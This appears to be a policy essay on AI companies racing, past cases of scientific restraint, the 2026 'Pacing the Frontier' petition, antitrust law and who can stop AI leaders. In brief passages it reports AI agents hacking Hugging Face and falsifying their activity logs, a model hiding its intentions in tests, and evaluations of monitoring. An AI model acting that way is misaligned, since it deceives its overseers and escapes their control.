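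Enmity depends on how bad a disaster would be compared with defeat. If defeat falls halfway between victory and disaster, enmity is 0.5, and two companies that know nothing about anyone's ability will take every precaution. Five companies will do so only if the gap between defeat and disaster is at least four times the gap between victory and defeat. A leader who expects a disaster to kill everyone should put that ratio well above four, unless losing seems almost as bad. Axios reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, came close to that view in September 2026, when he said that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters".

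### Moving first

In the model, a company that holds back alone can reduce the risk of disaster with little loss to its own chance of success. If both companies start at a safety level of 0.5 and only one raises its level to 0.6, the risk of disaster falls from 50 to 46 per cent, while the careful company's chance of success falls from 25 to 24.3 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues assumed the companies choose at the same time. If the second company can instead see that the first has raised its safety to 0.6, and believes it will stay there, the second does best by raising its safety to about 0.56, because it can now be more careful and still have a good chance of winning. The risk of disaster then falls to 42 per cent, and the first company's chance of success is 27.6 per cent, higher than before it raised its safety.

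A big step would put the first company at a much greater disadvantage. If it took every precaution while the second company stayed at 0.5, the risk would fall to 44 per cent, but the first company's chance of success would halve.

These figures come from convenient values of µ and *e* that nobody has measured. The model also has only one race with one winner, whereas a real company that falls behind may lose the customers and investors it needs for the next round. Still, the model gives some support to the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Irving thinks AI has become so dangerous that the companies are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do, and that one laboratory stopping would make it easier for others to stop. Mowshowitz did not agree in August 2026, but he was much less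 confident in his disagreement than he had been two weeks earlier.

The model also suggests that companies should be careful about what they disclose. News of a rival's abilities can make a race worse, but a company has to know about a rival's caution to follow it. Embedded evaluators could confirm a company's precautions without revealing how good its next AI model is, though it may be hard in practice to do one without the other.

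### Four attempts at restraint

In February 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. Physicists had just learned that uranium atoms could split, and Szilard feared that Germany would build a bomb. He asked Joliot-Curie to consider keeping secret any evidence that a chain reaction was possible. Szilard and Enrico Fermi delayed publishing their own results, but went ahead after Joliot-Curie's team published in March. In April the French team estimated that each split atom released three or four neutrons, enough to make a chain reaction look feasible. Within days, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry about a possible new explosive.

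Szilard was asking scientists to give up credit for a discovery that someone else could announce the next week, and a single refusal defeated his plan. Withholding papers worked better in 1940, when American journal editors helped. One unpublished result showed that pure graphite would work in a reactor, and keeping it secret may have helped steer German physicists towards heavy water, which was scarce.

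On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of America's stocks, without waiting for any other country to do the same. He gave up little, because the United States still had nuclear weapons and his advisers doubted that biological weapons would be much use in battle. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction, so stopping made sense even if no other country followed.

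Many countries followed, at least on paper. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Nixon's decision therefore did not stop the most dangerous rival, but it ended the American programme and its risk of accidents and theft.

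The pause on recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, began with one scientist, Paul Berg of Stanford University. In 1971 he postponed an experiment that would have put DNA from a tumour virus into human gut bacteria, after a colleague, Robert Pollack, questioned its safety. In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. There is no record of anyone breaking the pause. In February 1975, scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the risk. The next year, the National Institutes of Health made such precautions a condition of its grants.

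The most recent case concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet. The molecules of life are left- or right-handed, like gloves, and a mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite versions. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium. The predators that normally keep bacteria in check might also fail. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. They called on researchers not to make them, and on funders not to pay for the work, unless strong evidence showed the bacteria would be safe. Kate Adamala, one of the 38, had given up her own work towards a mirror cell.

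| Case | What restraint cost | Whether others followed | Whether anyone could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard, 1939 | Credit for a major discovery | The French team did not | Yes, but only once the secret was out |
| Nixon, 1969 | Little, because he had nuclear weapons | Many signed a treaty, but the Soviet Union cheated | No |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Several months of research | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Partly, through published papers |
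| Mirror bacteria, from 2024 | Little so far | So far | Partly, because few laboratories could attempt it |

It is too early to call the last case a success. In 2024 the scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so nobody has yet had to resist making one. Companies can also make individual mirror molecules for medicines without making a living cell, so they give up less by not making mirror bacteria.

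Berg's pause had a natural safeguard because academic biologists want credit for their work, and anyone who had secretly done a forbidden experiment could not have published it without revealing the breach. A state with a secret weapons programme can benefit from its work without disclosing it, as can an AI company that keeps its methods secret and sells the results.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

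On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The employees warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They said society might need to buy time, but every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They therefore asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

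The list had 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) reports 1,386 by November. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. According to an early count quoted by Mowshowitz, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed. Hardly anyone from the former xAI seems to have signed.

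Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios. Meta was more divided. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Zuckerberg complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

The signatories did not all want the same thing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes comments from some of them. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in.

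Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." His criticism is fair to Amodei, who can halt a training run at Anthropic, but not to most of the signatories, who can stop only their own work. The experts that Nolan (2026) cites in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* reply that no company can credibly slow down alone, and that the companies need a neutral body to verify that everyone is slowing down. A company cannot inspect its competitors, let alone a Chinese laboratory, but the executives who signed could also have announced what they would do by themselves, and at what point.

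In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg to remind them of past promises to pause, such as Meta's 2025 pledge that "we will stop development" if it could not reduce a critical risk. Sanders thought it was time to keep those promises. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had just treated its model Astra as having reached the "critical" level in the company's own policy and had locked it down. Altman still intended to release it soon.

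Nate Soares, who wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, welcomed the petition but thought it too soft. He argued that a bridge would close at once if experts disagreed over whether its chance of collapsing was modest or overwhelming. Its engineers would look bad, he added, if they began a joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring. The comparison also helps answer Sinofsky's critics, because engineers who believed their bridge was unsafe would not wait for other bridges to close before closing their own.

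### The antitrust problem

American companies that want to slow down together face a legal obstacle in the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal whatever its purpose, but they judge many other kinds of cooperation, such as common safety standards, by their overall effect on competition. A pact to delay more capable models resembles both kinds of agreement.

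In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument of this sort from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price on the grounds that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court reasoned that the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, so an industry cannot defend itself by arguing that competition itself is the danger. The AI companies' argument is uncomfortably close to the one the Court rejected.

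On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for pacing, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, which would make subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they want an injunction and triple damages. Their complaint relies on public statements and contains no leaked documents. In it, they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance.

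Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one, and a day later a colleague confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite these statements as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. An executive who asks for permission may therefore give plaintiffs evidence against the company.

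The case has an obvious weakness, because agreeing with an essay is not a promise to delay anything. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies committed to a common plan, which will be easier if the companies' talks covered the speed of development as well as safety methods.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to any company deciding by itself to slow down. A company therefore can't use antitrust law as an excuse for refusing to slow down alone, even though the law is an obstacle to companies slowing down together. The law may also discourage conditional promises, because a company that announced "we will pause if our rivals do" could sound as if it were inviting them to collude. A leader who wants to set an example is safer making an unconditional promise.

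The companies have found little sympathy in Washington. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant them an exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and exemptions. By October the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also distrust the companies' motives. Suspicion is reasonable, since a pact among the four leading companies could protect their position as well as the public.

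Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought that guidance from the authorities would help. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that suppress competition. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. A letter would be quicker than a new law and easier to withdraw, but it would not stop private lawsuits like the one in September.

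Competitors currently have little antitrust guidance on how they may cooperate. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) reports that the Biden administration, at the end of its term, withdrew guidelines that had stood since 2000. In February 2026 the two agencies asked for views on new ones. ICLE, a research centre for law and economics, argues that the harm from such uncertainty lies mainly in joint projects that firms never start. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller is less worried, and says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the laboratories already have more room to work together on safety than the argument about a waiver suggests.

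Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already lets companies make voluntary agreements under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks AI companies could use it to share safety practices, pay for outside evaluations and even coordinate delays. Such agreements would need the support of an administration that does not want a slowdown.

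### When holding back alone works

Leaders have kept to restraint most easily when they had to give up little. Nixon renounced biological weapons but still had nuclear ones, and Berg's pause on some gene-splicing experiments only delayed his work. Restraint is mostly harder for AI companies, which owe enormous sums for computing power and need new models to pay for it. But how much they lose depends on what they give up. A company that stopped letting AI systems run its research without close human supervision could still sell its existing models, much as Nixon kept his missiles. The comparison is imperfect, because many at these companies think automated research will decide who wins.

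Restraint has spread when the people who could defy it were few and shared the same fear. Szilard had only a few physicists to persuade to keep their fission research secret, but Joliot-Curie did not share his fear strongly enough and published. AI companies come closer to meeting the condition. A handful of them lead the field, and Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk have all said publicly that AI development needs to be paced. But Zuckerberg and the heads of Chinese companies could refuse to hold back, as Joliot-Curie did.

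Asking for something specific has also helped. Berg's letter listed particular experiments, so biologists knew what to avoid. A request to "slow down" is much vaguer. A ban on AI systems training their successors without human approval would be clearer, though the companies would have to define approval carefully because AI already writes so much of their code.

AI companies do worst on verification. Nixon could do without it because he did not need the Soviet Union to follow him, but an AI company that wants its rivals to follow has to convince them that its restraint is real. Embedded evaluators could provide some of that proof.

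A leader who cannot sustain a long halt could therefore still give up one dangerous practice for a fixed period, let outsiders confirm it, and see who follows. OpenAI's pauses lasted only days or weeks, so it is still a guess that rivals would race ahead during a longer one.

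## Who can overrule or remove these leaders

A leader who will not hold back may still have to if somebody else can stop the work. Rosenbacke and colleagues want everyone who builds, funds or regulates frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

1. Which people inside the organisation have the power to refuse, and who is answerable for a decision to go ahead?
2. Which outsiders examine that decision, and what powers do they have if they object?
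3. What will the organisation do once AI is producing new AI too quickly for people to review?

To pass the paper's test, an answer must include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested. "Since 1 March our head of security, Jane Smith, has been able to halt any training run, and she has halted two" includes all four, while "Our board takes safety seriously" includes none. A company that has never tested its power to stop can still pass if it admits this. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they might benefit if companies had to keep such records, but the questions are still good.

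Under Bovens's definition of accountability, leaders can be judged after they act. That is too late for a decision that could kill everyone, so the power to stop such a decision matters more than the power to punish the leaders who made it.

### OpenAI's board

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had every legal right to do this. But Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to go. Altman was back within four days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

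The evidence is mixed for the common view that this was a safety-minded board losing to money. An independent review found that the board fired Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so the two explanations overlap. The directors also weakened their position by telling staff almost nothing about their reasons. Many employees had been about to sell shares in the company, which now might collapse.

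OpenAI has since changed its structure. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation still chooses the commercial company's directors. An October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general gave the foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, does not sit on the company's board. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, to its own board.

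This arrangement is better than the one that failed in 2023, because the committee can stop a model without dismissing a popular chief executive. Its weakness is that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such people "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

OpenAI's safety framework also makes it fairly clear who is answerable for releasing a model. An internal group assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether the safeguards are good enough for release. The committee can overrule that decision but is not known to have done so.

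### Anthropic's trust after the share sale

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law lets it balance profit against the public good. But *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by Anthropic, says this legal form does not make its directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders". Anthropic thought the law was not enough, so it set up the trust, whose trustees are supposed to provide some of that accountability.

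*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, after the share sale of November 2026, the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the general vote, enough to choose the other three. In its filing, quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the company warns that members of the public who bought shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote.

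Anthropic's trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei themselves, even if they decide he is taking reckless risks. They would need all four of the directors they choose to outvote the three chosen by the founders. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a TechCrunch report, says the board's nominating committee can reject the trustees' choice for one of those four seats and send the matter to a staff vote. The same applies if the trustees try to remove that director without alleging misconduct. Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

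In a serious dispute, the trust's majority could therefore depend on Anthropic's employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing similarly and concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees might well side with the trustees, since many of them worry about the company's strongest models. But OpenAI's staff, who like Anthropic's had a lot of money at stake, sided with their chief executive in 2023.

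Vacancies also weaken the trust. In October 2026 one of its four board seats was empty, which left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the chief executive could break a tie under the charter in force before the share sale. The trustees could have prevented the even split by filling the seat.

Accounts of the trust's other powers conflict. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal, says the trust can stop company decisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the filing explicitly denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. The filing is better evidence because Anthropic could face lawsuits over false statements in it. However, the trust agreement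 is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether it gives the trustees further powers.

It is even less clear who could stop a particular model. The board's safety and risk committee has two members, the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring the company to leave such decisions to the board. He called the whole arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character" of the trustees.

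The four trustees in office are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, who ran the US central bank during the 2008 financial crisis and saw what happens when supervisors act too late. None of them has made a career in AI safety. The trustees choose their own successors and can serve any number of one-year terms, so nobody outside the company can remove a trustee who never challenges it.

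### Staff

Employees may have more practical power than either board. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that so few people can improve the best models that a company could not survive if many of them left. Researchers have used this leverage to resist military contracts and get their companies to create oversight bodies. But according to the essay, no single employee can stop a release, and when people resign in protest, others take their places.

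This power will probably shrink. AI already writes much of the companies' code, and their leaders expect it to take over more of the research. Staff who threaten to walk out have less leverage if the company can carry on without them. Those who want lasting rights, such as a seat on the board or a vote on dangerous training runs, should ask for them soon.

Employees can also warn outsiders if they can afford the financial risk. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked former employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped this practice after journalists exposed it.

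California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to their managers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for reports and update the person who made the report each month on their response. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Coxon worked on training models, so he probably would not have qualified. The law also doesn't protect someone who takes such a warning straight to the public, as he did.

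### Embedded evaluators and bank supervisors

Amodei has cited bank supervision as a model for the evaluators he wants inside AI companies. Rosenbacke and colleagues think this is a good comparison but that his plan leaves out what makes bank supervision work:

| | Bank supervisors | Evaluators under Anthropic's plan | What Rosenbacke and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The state, or a levy on all banks | Left open | A fund to which every laboratory contributes |
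| Steps of escalation | A question, a warning, then an order | No agreed steps, but evaluators may publish | A named executive, the board, then an independent body, with time limits |
| Power to halt | Can freeze a product, block a dividend or withdraw a licence | None | Can stop very large training runs, releases of very capable models, and agents leaving a test environment |

Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model hides its intentions in one test out of fifty, and the company considers this harmless. The evaluator can publish the finding, which might embarrass the company, but the company can still release the model and choose a different evaluator next year. A bank supervisor who found a comparable problem could order the bank to fix it before going ahead, and the bank could not replace the supervisor.

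A power to halt also helps only if regulators are willing to use it. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and taken many smaller measures, but it never used its strongest powers. The bank collapsed over a weekend in March 2023. When Silicon Valley Bank failed the same month, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve. AI evaluators with a legal power to halt might be just as reluctant to stop a training run that had cost a billion dollars.

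Evaluators set out their own conditions six days after Amodei's September essay, in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a network of twelve organisations. It says frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find. It also says evaluators should have full control over what they publish, and that each company should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them report their disagreements.

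The condition on payment is weaker than the rule for banks. It forbids a bonus for a favourable report but still lets an evaluator depend on fees from the company it is checking. An evaluator that needs the next contract has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee for the current one is fixed.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that the forum's members are independent. He points out that many depend on the same few charitable funders, and that people move between evaluators and AI companies. The head of one member organisation, for example, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, he argues that the forum's detailed rules on conflicts of interest overlook recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and allow donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

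Bak-Coleman dismisses claims that AI could destroy humanity as the work of cranks, but his criticism of the rules does not depend on that view. An evaluator who hopes to work for Anthropic next year has a conflict of interest whether or not AI is dangerous. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a fixed waiting period before an evaluator may take a job with the company, which would deal with much of this conflict. Past experience inside a company is harder to object to, because that is where most people learn to examine frontier models.

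Evaluators recognise that access may not be enough. Apollo Research, which tests models for signs that they are secretly working against their developers, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in companies' decisions. It proposes that a company state specific safety claims, which evaluators would then try to confirm or refute. For example, if a company claimed that its monitoring would catch any agent that tried to reach the internet, an evaluator could test the claim by making an agent try.

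Outside experts have not agreed on a common plan. Pielemeier compares the forum's letter with one that two American think tanks organised in October. Both letters call for shared standards, Pielemeier finds, but the various groups are working with little coordination. A company could exploit this by choosing the evaluators with the easiest standards.

### What the law allows

SB 53 applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each important new model, and send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in immediate danger.

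New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Neither law lets the state block a model. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so either law could face a federal lawsuit.

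SB 53 also defines an incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer can count too, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face injured nobody, though they falsified their own activity logs. OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably argue that the law did not require a report.

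The EU's AI Act is much stronger. The European Commission can demand access to a powerful model and appoint independent experts to examine it. It can also order a company to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it from the European market. Its AI Office is now asking for expert advice on embedded evaluations, according to the Commission's *Call for participants*. If the Commission made these evaluations a condition of selling in Europe, evaluators would no longer need a company's invitation.

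The penalties also differ enormously:

| Law | Maximum fine | What that means for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 8 minutes of revenue |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | About 8 minutes, then about 24 |
| EU AI Act | 3 per cent of yearly worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more | About $2 billion, or 11 days of revenue |

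The last column uses the $16.8 billion in revenue that Mowshowitz reports for Anthropic's third quarter of 2026. A $1 million fine would not deter a company of this size, although the bad publicity might. No frontier developer is known to have been fined under SB 53 or the EU's rules for these models.

### Whether executives are personally liable

All three laws fine companies, not the people who run them. If Altman approved a model that broke OpenAI's published framework, OpenAI would pay the fine.

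Shareholders can sue directors who made no real attempt to oversee a grave danger. In 2021 a Delaware judge let such a case go ahead against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX. The directors settled for $237.5 million, but their insurers paid. Shareholders at Meta or SpaceX could bring a similar lawsuit, but they could not outvote Zuckerberg or Musk.

Britain treats bankers more severely. Since 2016 senior managers of banks have had to accept responsibility for named areas. A senior manager can go to prison for up to seven years for a decision that makes the bank fail, if he or she knew of the risk and acted far below the standard that could reasonably be expected. This is close to the American definition of recklessness. A similar law for AI would have to punish people for taking the risk, before a disaster happens, because the courts might not survive the worst disasters.

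Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that people who face too much personal liability choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. They would judge leaders on whether they listened to the evidence and answered warnings in writing, rather than on outcomes. That seems right for AI, where even a careful decision may go wrong and years may pass before a careless one does.

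### Whether there is time

A check on these leaders can prevent harm only if it comes in time. The security alert at OpenAI on 27 June 2026 came only two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face on 11 July. Even if that alert had counted as an incident under SB 53, the 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen on 12 July, the day after the break-in. New York's deadline would have been 30 June, early enough for an official to ask why the tests were still running.

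Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish two figures for each new generation of AI: how long it took to build, and how long an independent team took to finish a review whose scope the team had set in advance. They call the unfinished checking "review debt". If a company finishes a new model every four months and one team needs six months to review each in turn, the debt grows with every model.

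| Model | Ready in month | Review finished in month | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 10 | 6 months |
| Second | 8 | 16 | 8 months |
| Third | 12 | 22 | 10 months |
| Fifth | 20 | 34 | 14 months |

Hiring a second team would stop the delay from growing, but each review would still end two months after the next model was ready. The company would have to build models more slowly, find a faster way to check them, or release them before the checks were finished.

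The two figures can mislead, since the speed of a review doesn't show its quality. A company could also make itself look good by defining the review narrowly. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want an independent supervisor to measure the times, and each company to announce in advance which checks it must complete before starting the next model. Without such a rule, the figures would only measure how far behind the checking was.

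### Voters and presidents

Voters can elect people who regulate a company, although they cannot dismiss its head. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8 per cent said too slowly. It is unclear how many of them would base their vote on the issue.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. The newsletter Transformer judged that AI seemed to have decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures. But it found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favouring safety did well, which should make legislators less afraid of the industry's money.

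Transformer says strong AI legislation is now much more likely, but Trump would have to sign it, or two-thirds of both houses would have to override his veto. From January 2027, the new majorities can summon Altman, Amodei and the others without his approval and require them to testify under oath. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas. A committee could learn a lot by asking each leader who could stop a training run and when anyone last did.

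Trump cannot stand for a third term, so voters can no longer punish him directly. Congress could remove him by impeachment, which takes a majority in the House and two-thirds of the Senate, but the Senate has never convicted a president. The vice-president and a majority of the cabinet could take away his powers within hours by declaring him unfit, but they owe their jobs to him, and if he objected, two-thirds of both houses would have to agree. Neither process would be quick enough to stop a sudden nuclear order.

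Autocrats can sometimes be removed. Khrushchev's colleagues voted him out of office in October 1964, partly because of the risks he had taken over Cuba. Xi has removed so many generals that it is now harder for anyone to remove him.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A company can also try to restrain a government, as Anthropic did in early 2026 when it refused to supply Claude to the Pentagon without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks broke down, the Pentagon canceled the contract and declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage military systems.

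In August a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

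The Pentagon has a good democratic argument. Americans elect a president and a Congress to decide how to defend the country, and they did not elect Amodei. A commander also needs to know that a weapon will work. If Claude were helping to direct missile defences, an executive in San Francisco could endanger soldiers by changing or withdrawing the model. A private citizen made a similar military decision for a country at war in 2022, when Musk refused Ukraine's request to extend his Starlink satellite service for an attack on the Russian fleet near Crimea.

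The argument for Anthropic is that governments have always depended on people who might refuse to cooperate. Mass surveillance used to need thousands of officials, some of whom would have objected or told a journalist. If AI does the work, the company that supplies it may be the last outsider able to object. The law also hasn't kept up with the technology. American agencies can buy large amounts of data about citizens without a warrant, and AI makes it possible to examine all of it, so a promise to obey the law protects citizens less than it seems to.

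Companies are a weak check, however. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the breakdown, so Anthropic's refusal alone could not prevent any particular use of AI. Anthropic also could not always tell how the military was using Claude. And the freedom that lets a company refuse on principle also lets it refuse for profit, or support surveillance that another company would reject.

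Elected officials should be able to overrule a company's limits, but they should do it by passing a law. Congress has not voted on whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance. The Pentagon decided on its own to accept no limits, then punished Anthropic, one of its suppliers, for asking for them. Until Congress acts, the fairest arrangement is probably an ordinary commercial one, in which Anthropic can decline to sell and the Pentagon can buy from someone else. The government reasonably worries that a supplier could alter a model during an operation, but it could require a copy that the supplier cannot change.

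### The checks compared

| Check | Who holds it | Can it stop a decision? | Has anyone used it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board and safety committee | The foundation's directors | Yes | The board dismissed Altman in 2023, but he returned in four days; no known halt by the committee |
| Anthropic's trust | Its trustees | Only through the directors it elects | It has chosen directors, but is not known to have removed one |
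| Staff | Researchers and engineers | Only if many act together | Yes, to bring Altman back |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside organisations | No, but they can publish | Too early to judge |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | State officials | No, but they can impose or seek fines | No known fines; RAISE is not yet in force |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Yes, within the EU market | No known case against a frontier model |
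| Federal orders | The president and agencies | Yes | Yes, against two Anthropic models in June 2026 |
| Courts | Judges | Yes, if someone sues | Yes, with split results in the Pentagon dispute |
| Elections | Voters | Only through the people they elect | Yes, but no federal law on frontier AI so far |
| Removal of a president | Congress, or the vice-president and cabinet | Not in time to stop a nuclear order | Never |
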